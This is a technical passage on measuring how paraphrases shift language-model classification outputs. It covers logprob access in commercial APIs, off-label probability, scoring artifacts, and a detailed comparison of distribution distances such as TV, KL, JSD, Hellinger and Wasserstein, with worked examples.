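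Turning reasoning off makes measurement easier, but the result may not apply to the same model with reasoning on. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) tested five recent models in both modes on ten pairs of paraphrased scenarios. In each mode, every model gave the same verdict on at least nine pairs. With so few pairs, each agreement rate is uncertain by about 0.20 either way, so the test could not have detected a moderate difference between the modes.

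### What commercial interfaces return

Anyone who runs a model on their own computers can read the probability of every token. Commercial interfaces return less. OpenAI's interface returns at most the 20 most probable tokens. A user in the OpenAI developer forum thread *Why doesn't the Responses API support logprobs?* posted a working request for all 20 from gpt-4.1-nano, an older model that does not reason before answering. If a label is missing from the list, we know only that its probability is no higher than that of the twentieth token.

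Token probabilities are harder to get from reasoning models. A reply in *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?* noted that OpenAI's reasoning models had not returned them since the first one, o1-preview. In January 2026, a user in the thread *GPT-5.1/5.2* got them from both models by setting the reasoning effort to "none", an option OpenAI lists in its developer reference. But the list came back empty when the user also turned on structured outputs, which force an answer into a fixed format. By the end of March, a reply in *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* said that an error refusing token probabilities was roughly what to expect from any model in the GPT-5 series.

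Users of Google's Gemini models reported similar problems. In *Get logprobs at output token level*, the interface rejected a request for token probabilities from gemini-2.0-flash. A reply in *OpenAI API compatibility and logprobs* confirmed that Gemini's OpenAI-compatible interface did not support them.

These are users' reports about older models, and support can change within months, so it is worth sending a test request to the exact model and settings before designing a study around token probabilities. Sampling is safer for a current commercial model because it works with any interface that returns text.

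### Probability outside the label set

The label words rarely receive all of a language model's probability. Suppose a model gives the following probabilities to the first token of its answer to an NLI problem, where "other" covers every token that is not a label:

| | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Paraphrase | 0.004 | 0.012 | 0.004 | 0.98 |
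| Original, rescaled | 0.63 | 0.32 | 0.05 | – |
| Paraphrase, rescaled | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.20 | – |

Rescaling divides each label's probability by the total for the three labels, so that they sum to 1. The TV between the rescaled distributions is 0.43. If we keep "other" as a fourth class instead, the TV is 0.93.

The figure of 0.43 measures how far the model's choice moves when it has to answer with one of the three labels. This is the relevant figure for a system that blocks all other outputs or picks the highest-scoring label. The figure of 0.93 measures how far the start of the model's answer moves when it can write anything. That matters if the next program expects a bare label and fails on anything else.

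Neither figure necessarily measures how far the model's judgement moved. Most of the 0.98 might be on the word "The", as the start of "The premise entails the hypothesis". Suppose the answers that start with some other token choose entailment, neutral and contradiction in the proportions 0.63, 0.32 and 0.05 for both the original and the paraphrase. If we read the label from each complete answer, the TV is only 0.01. The rescaled figure of 0.43 comes from the 2% of cases in which the model starts with a label, and those cases may be unusual.

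Rescaling can also hide a large change. If the paraphrase had received (0.012, 0.006, 0.001), the proportions would be the same as for the original, and the rescaled TV would be 0. With an "other" class, the TV would still be 0.93. Any report of a rescaled distance should therefore include the total probability of the labels for both texts (0.95 and 0.02 in the table). When the total is low, sampling complete answers works better, and "other" can then be reserved for answers that contain no label.

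Some of those answers are still informative. *Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning* (2026) describes a chat-tuned model, LLaDA-Instruct, that was given examples with only two labels but sometimes answered with a third word, almost always "neutral". When it was given no examples, its stray answers included numbers, star ratings and "yes" or "no". The version without chat training never answered outside the label set. In sentiment classification, "neutral" is a sensible answer for a lukewarm review, whereas a star rating is in the wrong format. It therefore helps to keep the text of stray answers and count the common kinds separately.

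Assigning stray answers to a real label is riskier. Dutta and Banducci matched such answers to the closest category with an NLI model, and deleted stray words or replaced them with "neither". Since "neither" was also one of their three labels, a prompt that produced more nonsense could appear to produce more neutral judgements.

### How much sensitivity comes from scoring

Models may be more stable than published results suggest if a change in format can be mistaken for a change in judgement. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue this in detail in *Flaw or Artifact?*. They tested seven models, including GPT-4.1-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemma-2, on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates each. The templates varied the wording of the instructions, the option labels (letters or numbers) and the requested form of answer, but not the questions.

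Hua and colleagues scored five of the benchmarks in two ways. The first used fixed rules, which compared the probabilities of the options on multiple-choice questions and matched text or extracted answers on the others. In the second, another language model judged whether each response was correct, given the question and the correct answer. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, Gemma-2's accuracy under the fixed rules ranged from 0.25 to 0.90 across the templates, with a standard deviation of 0.28. The standard deviation under the model judge was 0.005.

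The ranking of models also became more stable. The average correlation between two templates' rankings of the four open models rose from 0.30 to 0.92 on ARC-Challenge, but only from 0.15 to 0.50 on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. On the mathematics benchmark MATH, the fixed rules already recognised equivalent expressions, and the two methods gave almost the same correlation (0.96), so good rules can work as well as a judge. The ARC-Challenge results barely changed when a second model judged the answers.

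The templates may explain why the option probabilities were so unreliable. One template specifies the answer format "I have chosen option [choice]". A model that follows this instruction starts with "I", so the probability of "A" as the first token is a poor guide to which option it will choose. The 0.98 in the NLI example has the same problem.

Scoring problems also affect more recent models. *CAVEWOMAN* (2026) tested models on compressed wordings of questions and counted an answer as wrong if a program could not extract it. In 45 of 80 combinations of model, dataset and condition, the program extracted fewer than 95% of the answers to the original questions. In the worst case it extracted 3.7%, and the compressed wording appeared to improve accuracy by five percentage points. *CAVEWOMAN* does not report accuracy gains where extraction from the originals fell below 95%, a sensible rule for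 paraphrase studies too.

Hua and colleagues give strong evidence that poor scoring exaggerates sensitivity to templates, but this does not mean that predictions stay the same under paraphrase. They reworded the instructions but not the questions, so they did not test input paraphrases. They also measured accuracy rather than changes in individual answers, and used greedy decoding, which gives one answer per prompt and no distribution over labels.

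Their human check shows that average accuracy can hide changes in individual answers. Annotators scored answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. On ARC-Challenge, the standard deviation of Gemma-2's accuracy was only 0.005, but its answers to 14% of the questions were correct under some templates and wrong under others. This happened on 48% of the questions in GPQA Diamond and 27% over all six benchmarks. The criterion is strict because one deviation in 12 is enough to count a question. An independent 2.6% chance of deviating on each template would produce the 27%. Even so, some answers still changed after the annotators had removed most of the formatting problem.

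In *When Format Changes Meaning*, Kang, Baek and colleagues compared the predictions themselves and found that minor format changes altered them, even in GPT-4o. This is compatible with the stable accuracy Hua and colleagues found.

A judge can also help measure a distance, but it needs a different task. Given the list of labels and the response, it should report which label, if any, the response expresses. It should not be given the correct answer, which might influence how it classifies an ambiguous response.

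### Changed labels and changed formats

Several studies from 2026 count label changes and format changes separately. The clearest is Maiti and Chowdhury's *Probing Instruction Execution Stability of Large Language Models under Semantic Paraphrase*. They had eight open models sort 4,000 news articles from the AG News dataset into four categories, using the original instructions and three paraphrases of them, each run three times. The models had to reply in JSON, a standard format for structured data, with the category, a supporting quotation and three key phrases. To compare labels, the researchers accepted any output that clearly named a category, even if the JSON was broken.

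The table gives the results for four of the models. For each one, it uses the paraphrase that produced the least usable JSON:

| Model | Usable JSON, original | Usable JSON, paraphrase | Same label for original and paraphrase | Same label in all three runs of the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.99 | 0.31 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.95 | 0.15 | 0.83 | 0.88 |
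| Olmo-3-7B | 0.38 | 0.14 | 0.35 | 0.34 |

For Qwen2.5, two of the three paraphrases reduced the share of usable JSON from 0.99 to 0.31, while 94–95% of the labels stayed the same. In one example, the model labelled an article "Sports" with both the original prompt and the paraphrase, but with the paraphrase it left out the brackets around the list of key phrases, which made the JSON invalid. A program that accepted only valid JSON would have recorded a large drop in performance, although the labels hardly changed.

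Paraphrasing the instructions did change Llama-3's labels a little. Two runs of the original instructions must agree at least as often as all three do, so agreement between runs was at least 0.88. Agreement with the paraphrase was 0.83, and rerunning the model does not explain this gap of at least five percentage points. The runs used temperature 0.2 and top-p 0.9, so most shifts in probability that did not change the top label would not have shown up in the output.

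Olmo-3 looks like an exception, probably because many of its outputs contained no readable label and counted as disagreements. One of its paraphrases had an agreement of only 0.20, while random guessing among four equally common categories would give 0.25. Maiti and Chowdhury conclude that paraphrasing affected Olmo-3's labels as well as its format, but the three runs of the original instructions agreed only 34% of the time, so the paraphrases are not the main cause of the disagreement. Putting outputs without a readable label in an "other" class would show how many labels were missing and how many had changed.

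Liu and Meng (2026) report a more extreme result in *Paraphrase-Induced Output-Mode Collapse*. They wrote five variants of each of 150 prompts and tested five small models from 2025 at temperature zero. When the original prompt asked for a bare label or option, only about 22% of the responses to the variants contained the correct one. Liu and Meng describe the other 78% as falling outside the set of possible answers, often because the model responded in conversational prose. They call this output-mode collapse and found that it depended more on the type of task than on the model.

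The 78% is not the rate at which the model changed its judgement, because a prose response may express the right answer in words that a search for the exact label would miss. Some of the 78% may also be valid but wrong labels, since the two shares add up to 100% and leave no separate category for them. The figure is evidence of sensitivity to wording only to the extent that the variants still asked for a bare label. A rewording that drops "answer with one word" changes the task, and prose is then a reasonable response.

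Other changes to a prompt can cause either kind of failure, and accuracy alone does not distinguish them. *In-Context Collapse in Vision-Language Models and How to Mitigate it?* (2026) added more and more worked examples to the prompts of image-classification models. Qwen2-VL-2B's accuracy fell by half, but every output was still a valid label, so the model's choices had changed. Accuracy also collapsed in two smaller models, but 90–98% of their outputs were no longer valid labels.

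Labels can also change when the required format stays the same. *Global Automation Atlas* (2026), a study of which work tasks AI could automate, used GPT-5.4 to reword its labelling instructions three times while keeping the output fields, permitted values and numerical thresholds unchanged. Depending on the rewording, 11–16% of tasks switched between "exposed" and "not exposed" to automation. Most of these shifts were probably small, because 96–98% of tasks stayed within one step of their original place on a finer scale of exposure. Some tasks might also have switched if the study had rerun the original instructions.

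## Choosing a distance between two distributions

The formula for the average shift works with any distance *d* between P and Q, but the choice of distance affects the result. Gibbs and Su (2002), in *On choosing and bounding probability metrics*, compare ten distances and show that conclusions about how quickly one distribution approaches another can depend on which is used. Only a few of the ten are useful for a classifier with a handful of labels. Two invented NLI pairs show how these few differ. In pair A, the prediction moves from (0.60, 0.30, 0.10) to (0.40, 0.50, 0.10), and in pair B, it moves from (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) to (0.60, 0.30, 0.10).

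### Total variation distance

Write pⱼ and qⱼ for the probabilities that P and Q give to label *j*. The total variation distance, which came to 0.20 for pair A and 0.38 for pair B, is

TV(P, Q) = ½ Σⱼ |pⱼ − qⱼ|

The distance ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that have no label in common. Swapping P and Q doesn't change it, and it is still defined when some labels have probability zero.

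TV is the amount of probability that has to move to turn P into Q. It is also the largest change in the probability of any set of labels. In pair B, the probability of "anything but entailment" rises from 0.02 to 0.40. If a system samples its label from the output distribution, a paraphrase therefore cannot change its expected accuracy on that input by more than the TV. This limit does not apply to a system that always picks the top label, because a tiny shift in probability can turn a correct answer into a wrong one.

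Price, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Total Variation Distance Estimation in Autoregressive Models*, describe another way to interpret TV. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin to choose between P and Q, draws one label from the chosen distribution and shows us only the label. Our best guess about which distribution it came from will be wrong with probability (1 − TV)/2. That is 40% for pair A and 31% for pair B, compared with 50% if the distributions were identical.

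### Kullback-Leibler divergence

The Kullback-Leibler divergence (KL) compares probabilities by their ratio:

KL(P‖Q) = Σⱼ pⱼ log₂(pⱼ / qⱼ)

KL is the average strength of the evidence, in bits, that a label drawn from P came from P and not Q. One bit of evidence means that the label is twice as likely under P as under Q. KL is never negative and has no upper limit.

Swapping P and Q usually changes the result. For pair A, KL(P‖Q) is 0.130 bits and KL(Q‖P) is 0.134, so the order hardly matters. For pair B they are 0.611 and 1.380. The contribution of each label shows why:

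| Pair B | P | Q | Part of KL(P‖Q) | Part of KL(Q‖P) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 0.98 | 0.60 | 0.694 | −0.425 |
| Neutral | 0.01 | 0.30 | −0.049 | 1.472 |
| Contradiction | 0.01 | 0.10 | −0.033 | 0.332 |

The paraphrase makes "neutral" 30 times as likely, a log-ratio of 4.9 bits. KL(P‖Q) weights this log-ratio by the label's original probability, 0.01, so this term barely affects the total. KL(Q‖P) weights it by the new probability, 0.30, and the term dominates the total. In pair A, no probability changes by a factor of more than 1.67, and the two directions give nearly the same value.

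KL(Q‖P) is large when the paraphrase makes a label likely that the original almost ruled out, and KL(P‖Q) is large in the reverse case. Neither wording is the correct reference for the other, so there is usually no reason to prefer one direction. An exception is a system tuned on the original wordings, where KL(Q‖P) shows how unexpected the labels for new wordings would be.

The usual way to remove the dependence on order is to average the two directions. This symmetrised KL is 0.132 bits for pair A and 0.995 for pair B. Some authors add the two directions instead, which doubles the figures.

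Zero probabilities are a more serious problem. KL(P‖Q) is infinite if Q gives zero probability to any label that has nonzero probability under P. Suppose we sample 20 answers for each wording and get 14 entailment, 5 neutral and 1 contradiction for the original (P), and 15, 5 and 0 for the paraphrase (Q). The counts differ by only one answer in 20, so TV is 0.05, but KL(P‖Q) and its symmetrised version are both infinite.

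Replacing the zero with a small number makes KL finite, but the result depends on the number chosen. KL(P‖Q) becomes 0.21 bits with 0.001 and 1.38 bits with 10⁻¹⁰. The second value equals the larger KL for pair B, where more than a third of the probability moved. KL is safest with the softmax of a trained classifier, which never gives an exact zero except through rounding. Zeros are common with sampled answers and with settings that discard unlikely tokens.

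### Jensen-Shannon divergence and Hellinger distance

The Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) avoids infinities by comparing P and Q with their midpoint, M = (P + Q)/2:

JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M)

M gives nonzero probability to every label that has nonzero probability under P or Q, so neither term can be infinite. JSD is symmetric and ranges from 0 to 1 bit. In the coin-toss game, it is the average information a label gives about the result of the toss. This average is 0.033 bits for pair A and 0.187 bits for pair B, compared with the 1 bit needed to know the result for certain. The square root of JSD is the Jensen-Shannon distance, which is 0.181 for pair A and 0.433 for pair B.

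The Hellinger distance measures how much P and Q overlap:

H(P, Q) = √(1 − Σⱼ √(pⱼqⱼ))

The sum is the overlap, which is 1 for identical distributions and 0 for distributions with no label in common. It is 0.977 for pair A and 0.853 for pair B, giving Hellinger distances of 0.151 and 0.383. This distance is also symmetric and finite. It is convenient when a system assigns several independent labels to each text, such as a topic and a sentiment, because the overlaps multiply, as Gibbs and Su note. Similarly, KL values for independent labels add, but TV has no such rule.

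JSD and Hellinger distance remain sensitive to labels with probabilities near zero, so one stray answer can look like a substantial shift. In the example with 20 samples, the Hellinger distance is 0.159, slightly more than in pair A, even though only a quarter as much probability moved. JSD is 0.026, not far below pair A's 0.033.

TV also grows in proportion to the amount of probability moved, while KL and JSD grow roughly with its square for modest shifts. If the paraphrase in pair A had moved half as much probability, TV would halve, but KL and JSD would fall to about a quarter. A small KL or JSD can therefore be misleading. In pair A, JSD is only 0.033, even though a fifth of the probability moved and the label flipped.

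The table lists these properties, with KL and JSD in bits. Its last row is the Wasserstein distance, which weights the probability moved between labels by how far apart they are, and equals TV when every two different labels are 1 apart.

| Distance | Range | Symmetric | Effect of a zero probability | Pair A | Pair B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TV | 0 to 1 | yes | none | 0.20 | 0.38 |
| KL(P‖Q) | 0 to infinity | no | infinite if the zero is only in Q | 0.130 | 0.611 |
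| KL(Q‖P) | 0 to infinity | no | infinite if the zero is only in P | 0.134 | 1.380 |
| Symmetrised KL | 0 to infinity | yes | infinite if the zero is in just one | 0.132 | 0.995 |
| JSD | 0 to 1 | yes | finite | 0.033 | 0.187 |
| Jensen-Shannon distance | 0 to 1 | yes | finite | 0.181 | 0.433 |
| Hellinger | 0 to 1 | yes | finite | 0.151 | 0.383 |
| Wasserstein, all costs 1 | 0 to 1 | yes | none | 0.20 | 0.38 |

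Every distance puts pair B above pair A, but by very different factors: 1.9 for TV and about 10 for KL(Q‖P).

### How far the probabilities must move for a flip

To see why a label flip needs a TV of at least half the original margin, suppose label *a* is on top for the original and label *c* for the paraphrase. At the start, *a* leads *c* by at least the margin, *m*. By the end that lead has gone, so the fall in *a* and the rise in *c* must add up to at least *m*:

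(pₐ − qₐ) + (q꜀ − p꜀) ≥ m

TV is the largest change in the probability of any set of labels, so neither bracket can exceed it. Therefore 2 × TV ≥ m, so TV ≥ m/2.

Both pairs satisfy the bound. Pair A flips with a TV above the 0.15 minimum needed for a flip, and pair B, whose TV is below its minimum of 0.485, does not flip.

We can strengthen the bound by also using the paraphrase's margin. After a flip, *c* leads *a* by at least the new margin, so the two changes must add up to at least the sum of both margins, and TV must be at least the average of the margins. In pair A the margins are 0.30 and 0.10, and their average equals the measured TV of 0.20. A switch between two confident answers, each with a margin of 0.90, needs a TV of at least 0.90.

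A large TV does not guarantee that the top label changes. If (0.50, 0.30, 0.20) becomes (0.50, 0.10, 0.40), TV is 0.20, twice the half-margin of 0.10, but the top label stays the same because probability moved only between the other two labels.

This bound affects how to interpret a comparison between flipped and unflipped predictions. Arakelyan and colleagues found that JSD was 0.51 higher when the paraphrase changed the predicted label than when it did not. Their models were usually confident on the original pairs, so a flip usually required a large shift. A gap was therefore expected, but its size indicates how far the flipped predictions moved.

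### Pinsker's inequality

Some studies report only KL. Pinsker's inequality gives an upper limit on TV in that case:

TV ≤ √(KL / 2)

KL must be in nats here, meaning it is computed with natural logarithms. One bit is 0.693 nats, so with KL in bits the limit is √(0.347 × KL). For pair A, KL(P‖Q) gives a limit of 0.212, just above the true TV of 0.20. For pair B, it gives a limit of 0.460, and the true TV is 0.38. Either direction of KL is valid, and the smaller one gives the tighter limit. For pair B, KL(Q‖P) gives a looser limit of 0.691.

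The inequality guarantees that TV is small when KL is small, but as Price and colleagues point out, KL can be infinite even when TV is arbitrarily small. The inequality stops being useful when KL exceeds 2 nats (2.89 bits), because its upper limit on TV is then greater than 1, the highest value TV can take.

Pinsker's inequality and the margin bound together give a test that can rule out a flip. If KL in bits is below 0.72 × m², where m is the original margin, the top label cannot have changed. For pair B the threshold is 0.679 bits and KL(P‖Q) is 0.611, so the test rules out a flip. For pair A the threshold is 0.065 bits and KL is above it in both directions, so the test is inconclusive.

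Pinsker's inequality also holds for averages, so the average TV over a test set is at most the square root of half the average KL. The midpoint of two distributions is half their TV away from each, so applying the inequality to each distribution's divergence from the midpoint shows that TV is at most 1.18 times the Jensen-Shannon distance in bits. *Extremum Problems with Total Variation Distance and their Applications* (2013) gives an inequality that, when rescaled, shows that TV lies between H² and 1.41 × H, where H is the Hellinger distance.

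These limits can expose errors in a calculation. For example, Dutta and Banducci reported average JSDs below 0.0001 for tweets whose labels changed, which would mean an average TV of at most 0.012. If the models were choosing their most probable label, the margins before and after the change would also have to average at most 0.012. Almost every one of these tweets would need to have been a near-tie under both prompts, which is hard to believe.

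### Labels with a natural order

In sentiment classification, "neutral" lies between "positive" and "negative", but TV does not take this order into account. Suppose the model assigns the original review probabilities of (0.80, 0.15, 0.05) for positive, neutral and negative. One paraphrase moves 0.20 from positive to neutral, giving (0.60, 0.35, 0.05). Another moves 0.20 from positive to negative, giving (0.60, 0.15, 0.25). TV is 0.20 for both, although the second is a larger change in predicted sentiment.

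The Wasserstein distance takes the order into account. We choose a cost for moving a unit of probability between each pair of labels, then find the cheapest way to turn P into Q:

W(P, Q) = minimum of Σⱼₖ (amount moved from j to k) × (cost from j to k)

If neighbouring labels are 1 apart and the extremes are 2 apart, the move to neutral gives a distance of 0.20 × 1 = 0.20 and the move to negative gives 0.20 × 2 = 0.40. When the labels lie on a line with equal steps of 1, a quicker way to get the same distance is to add up the probabilities from one end and sum the absolute differences between P's running totals and Q's. The running totals for the original are 0.80 and 0.95, leaving out the last, which is always 1. The move to neutral changes only the first total, by 0.20, and the move to negative changes both by that amount, so the sums are again 0.20 and 0.40.

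The Wasserstein distance ranges from 0 to the largest cost, handles zero probabilities and is symmetric if the costs are. *Statistical Aspects of Wasserstein Distances* (2018) relates it to TV through the smallest and largest distances between labels. All moved probability travels at least the smallest distance and at most the largest, so the result here must lie between TV × 1 and TV × 2, and the two paraphrases are at opposite ends of that range.

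JSD also gives different values for these paraphrases, 0.040 and 0.063 bits, but not because of the order. The move to negative scores higher because "negative" started with a lower probability than "neutral". If we swap those two starting probabilities, so that the original is (0.80, 0.05, 0.15), the values swap too, and the move to neutral scores higher.

A simpler alternative is to score positive, neutral and negative as 1, 0 and −1 and compare the average scores. The averages fall by 0.20 and 0.40, which agrees with the Wasserstein distances. But movements in opposite directions can cancel out in the average. If the prediction for a review goes from (0.10, 0.80, 0.10) to (0.30, 0.40, 0.30), the average score stays at 0, while the Wasserstein distance is 0.40.

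The evaluator chooses the distances between labels. Equal steps treat a move from positive to neutral as mattering as much as one from neutral to negative, and someone screening for complaints might disagree. The choice is harder in NLI. One could treat entailment, neutral and contradiction as a scale of how well the premise supports the hypothesis, in which case pair A would score 0.20 and pair B 0.47. Arakelyan and colleagues partly follow this approach by separately counting switches between entailment and contradiction as the more drastic ones. But "neutral" can also mean that the premise is about something else, which is not obviously halfway between the other labels. Unless the evaluator has a reason to use the scale, it is safer to set the same distance between every pair of labels, which gives TV.

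### The Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic is the largest difference between the running totals of two distributions, so the outcomes must have an order. *Fundamentals of Stein's method* (2011) contrasts it with TV, which is the largest difference in the probability of any set of outcomes. The Kolmogorov version considers only sets of the form "everything up to this point". For NLI labels, those sets depend on the arbitrary order in which the labels are listed.

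Suppose a paraphrase changes the model's probabilities for entailment, neutral and contradiction from (0.50, 0.30, 0.20) to (0.40, 0.50, 0.10). The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which is the largest gap between the running totals, is 0.10 with the labels in that order. It is 0.20 if we list neutral first, even though the predictions are the same. Total variation (TV) is 0.20 in any order. With three labels, the statistic can be as low as half the TV when the label that changed most is in the middle.

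Arakelyan and colleagues applied this statistic to NLI predictions and found it was 0.54 higher for changed labels than for unchanged ones. They describe it as a test of whether two sets of samples come from the same distribution, which could mean either of two calculations. If they used running totals over the labels, the result depends on the order of the labels. If they treated the probabilities as the samples, the result doesn't depend on which label each probability belongs to. A change from (0.90, 0.05, 0.05) to (0.05, 0.90, 0.05) would then score 0, because both sets contain the same three numbers. Their JSD figures have neither problem and are better evidence of a shift.

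Even for ordered labels, the Wasserstein distance is a better choice than the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic is 0.20 for both of the sentiment paraphrases above because it measures the largest difference between running totals but not how many of them differ.

### Why authors choose JSD, symmetrised KL or TV

JSD is common in work on NLI and paraphrase. Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020), in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference*, collected 100 human labels for each of 4,645 examples and measured how closely older models such as BERT matched the distribution of those labels. They preferred the Jensen-Shannon distance to KL because it is symmetric, ranges from 0 to 1 and is a metric in the mathematical sense. Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, compared answers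 to paraphrased questions and chose JSD because it is symmetric and has a fixed upper limit.

These are good reasons to avoid KL, but not to prefer JSD to TV or Hellinger distance, which have the same properties. Arakelyan and colleagues call JSD a metric, but only its square root is one. JSD itself violates the triangle inequality, which requires that the distance between two distributions be no greater than the sum of their distances to any third. The JSD between (1, 0) and (0, 1) is 1 bit, but each is only 0.311 bits from (0.5, 0.5), for a total of 0.623. This doesn't matter when we average the distance between each original and its paraphrases, but it does if we use those distances to bound how far apart two paraphrases can be, or to group inputs by distance.

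A stronger argument for JSD is that it gives more weight to changes in rare labels. Suppose one paraphrase moves 0.04 of probability from entailment to neutral, turning (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) into (0.94, 0.05, 0.01). Another turns (0.50, 0.40, 0.10) into (0.46, 0.44, 0.10). TV is 0.04 in both cases, but JSD is about eight times larger in the first, where neutral was rare and became five times as likely. An evaluator may want that emphasis if the rare label triggers an alarm.

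KL takes the same emphasis much further, which can reverse a ranking. Nie and colleagues tested nine models on examples from SNLI, the dataset based on photograph captions. DistilBERT, a small model, was the closest to the human labels by KL and the furthest from them by Jensen-Shannon distance. It tends to spread its probability evenly, so it avoids the very high KL that a confident model gets when it nearly rules out a label that some people chose.

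Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Seeing the Big through the Small*, provide an even clearer case. On 341 NLI examples, they compared Nie and colleagues' human labels with several other distributions, including one based on labels by four experts and one that simply gave each label a probability of one third:

| Distance from the 100 human labels | KL | Jensen-Shannon distance | TV |
|---|---|---|---|
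| Labels by four experts | 3.604 | 0.282 | 0.296 |
| One third for every label | 0.364 | 0.307 | 0.350 |

By KL, the distribution that contains no information about the examples is ten times closer than the experts, while the other two distances put the experts closer. When only four people choose among three labels, they often leave one unused, so its estimated probability is zero. The KL of 3.604 is finite only if the calculation replaced those zeros with a small number, and the choice of number would strongly affect the result. Estimating P and Q from a few sampled answers can cause the same problem.

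Symmetrised KL suits some purposes. Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi (2025), in *The Flaw of Averages*, used it to group benchmark questions on which a model makes similar predictions. They averaged the two directions of KL, divided the result by its median over the benchmark and converted it into a similarity between 0 and 1. The conversion limits the effect of very large values, because two questions that are extremely far apart get a similarity near 0. Dividing by the median removes the effect of the logarithm's base, but it also makes each value relative to the other questions in the benchmark. If every divergence doubled, the similarities would not change, so the method cannot be used to measure how sensitive a model is overall.

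Price and colleagues argue for using TV to measure how much a language model's output changes when different software runs it. They write that KL generally cannot be estimated reliably from samples, because an unseen outcome may or may not have probability zero. KL also becomes infinite after harmless changes, such as keeping the 20 most probable tokens instead of the top 30. They ran a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, on two popular inference engines and measured a TV of 0.586 between their 500-token responses. About half of that came from responses containing a token to which one engine gave zero probability, which would have made KL infinite.

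KL is still the default in work on language models because the KL between two distributions over long responses is a sum of average contributions from each token, which makes it easy to calculate. TV can't be split up this way. This advantage matters for free text, but not for a classifier that outputs one of three labels, where calculating TV takes a single line of arithmetic.

Price and colleagues also note that TV saturates, staying close to 1 once two distributions have almost nothing in common, while KL can keep growing. This seldom matters in classification. If a paraphrase has moved 99% of the probability to another label, a user will hardly care whether the old label now has a probability of 0.01 or 0.0001. TV's more serious weakness is its insensitivity to rare labels, which can be addressed by reporting JSD alongside it.

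### One name, several numbers

Published distances are often hard to compare because the same name covers different calculations. "JSD" may mean the divergence or its square root, and the logarithm may have base 2 or base *e*. For pair A, the four combinations are:

| | Bits | Nats |
|---|---|---|
| Jensen-Shannon divergence | 0.033 | 0.023 |
| Jensen-Shannon distance (square root) | 0.181 | 0.151 |

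The largest value is eight times the smallest. Nie et al. and Chen et al. use "JSD" for the square root of the Jensen-Shannon divergence, while Arakelyan et al. use it for the divergence itself. Some differences between their figures therefore come from the definitions, not the models.

Running a program on the distributions (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.5) shows which version of the Jensen-Shannon measure it calculates. The divergence is 0.311 in bits and 0.216 in nats, and the corresponding square roots are 0.558 and 0.465.

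The same test reveals a discrepancy in the study by Moore and colleagues, who averaged the JSD between each answer and a central distribution. Their printed formula has no square root and ranges from 0 to 1. For two completely opposite answers, the central distribution is (0.5, 0.5), so the highest possible average under this formula is 0.311. They give the maximum as about 0.46 with two labels and 0.56 with three. Both figures match the square root of the JSD in nats, which the Jensen-Shannon function in SciPy, a widely used Python library, returns by default. Their comparisons between models still hold because they used one calculation throughout, but their values should not be compared with divergences from other studies.

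Units can differ even within one paper. Nie and colleagues report an average entropy of 0.80 for the human labels on their SNLI examples, and an average KL of 0.546 from those labels to a uniform guess. With three labels, this KL equals log 3 minus the entropy, so the two figures are consistent only if the entropy is in bits and the KL is in nats. A KL of 0.546 nats implies an entropy of 0.553 nats, which is 0.80 bits.

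TV and Hellinger distance involve no logarithm, but their scales vary between papers. Some papers, including *Extremum Problems with Total Variation Distance and their Applications*, omit the factor of 1/2 in TV, which would give pair A a value of 0.40. Gibbs and Su use a Hellinger distance with a maximum of 1.41, which gives pair A a value of 0.214, and they warn that other authors call its square the Hellinger distance. A report should therefore state the formula, the base of any logarithm and the maximum value.

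Moore and colleagues sometimes got infinite JSD values when a model gave one label all the probability. JSD cannot be infinite, so the cause was numerical, as they say. They fixed it by adding 10⁻¹⁰ to every value and rescaling. This is harmless for JSD because the midpoint keeps the ratios small, but the same fix for KL would produce the arbitrary values described earlier.

### Matching the distance to the purpose

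TV is the best default for unordered labels. It is easy to explain, remains well defined when some probabilities are zero, and shows directly whether a flip was possible. Other distances are better for particular purposes, and an evaluator who saves P and Q for every pair can calculate them later without running the model again.

| Purpose | Distance | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting how much probability moved between unordered labels | TV | Small changes in rare labels count for little |
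| Checking whether the shift was large enough for a flip | TV, with the margins of P and Q | A large TV does not guarantee a flip |
| Ordered labels, such as negative, neutral and positive | Wasserstein | The costs are a choice and belong in the report |
| Giving extra weight to changes in rare labels | JSD or Hellinger | A few stray samples can produce a large value |
| Detecting labels that the original almost ruled out | KL(Q‖P) | Needs exact probabilities without zeros |
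| Comparing paraphrases with each other or grouping inputs | TV, Hellinger or Jensen-Shannon distance | KL and JSD break the triangle inequality |
| Combining several independent labels for one text | Hellinger or KL | The labels must really be independent |
| Comparing with published results | Whatever the earlier study used | Check the base, the square root and the scale |

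## Averaging over paraphrases and inputs

A test set of 500 inputs with five paraphrases each produces 2,500 distances, which studies usually reduce to one number. The formula for the average shift, D, calculates every distance before averaging. Averaging the predictions first and then calculating the distance can hide a large shift.

Suppose a two-label classifier assigns (0.8, 0.2) to one input and (0.2, 0.8) to its paraphrase. It assigns (0.2, 0.8) to a second input and (0.8, 0.2) to its paraphrase. Each paraphrase moves 0.6 of the probability, so the average TV distance is 0.6. If we average the distributions first, the originals and the paraphrases both come to (0.5, 0.5), and the distance between them is 0.

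With TV, KL or JSD, the distance between averages can never exceed the average distance, because movements in opposite directions cancel. If both inputs had moved from (0.8, 0.2) to (0.2, 0.8), the two results would be equal, with a TV of 0.6. The distance between averages measures how much paraphrasing changes the overall share of each label, which may matter more to someone who uses a classifier only to count positive reviews.

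Accuracy also hides changes that cancel out, as when a paraphrase makes one answer right and another wrong. *ProSA* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) therefore measures sensitivity on each question rather than on a whole dataset.

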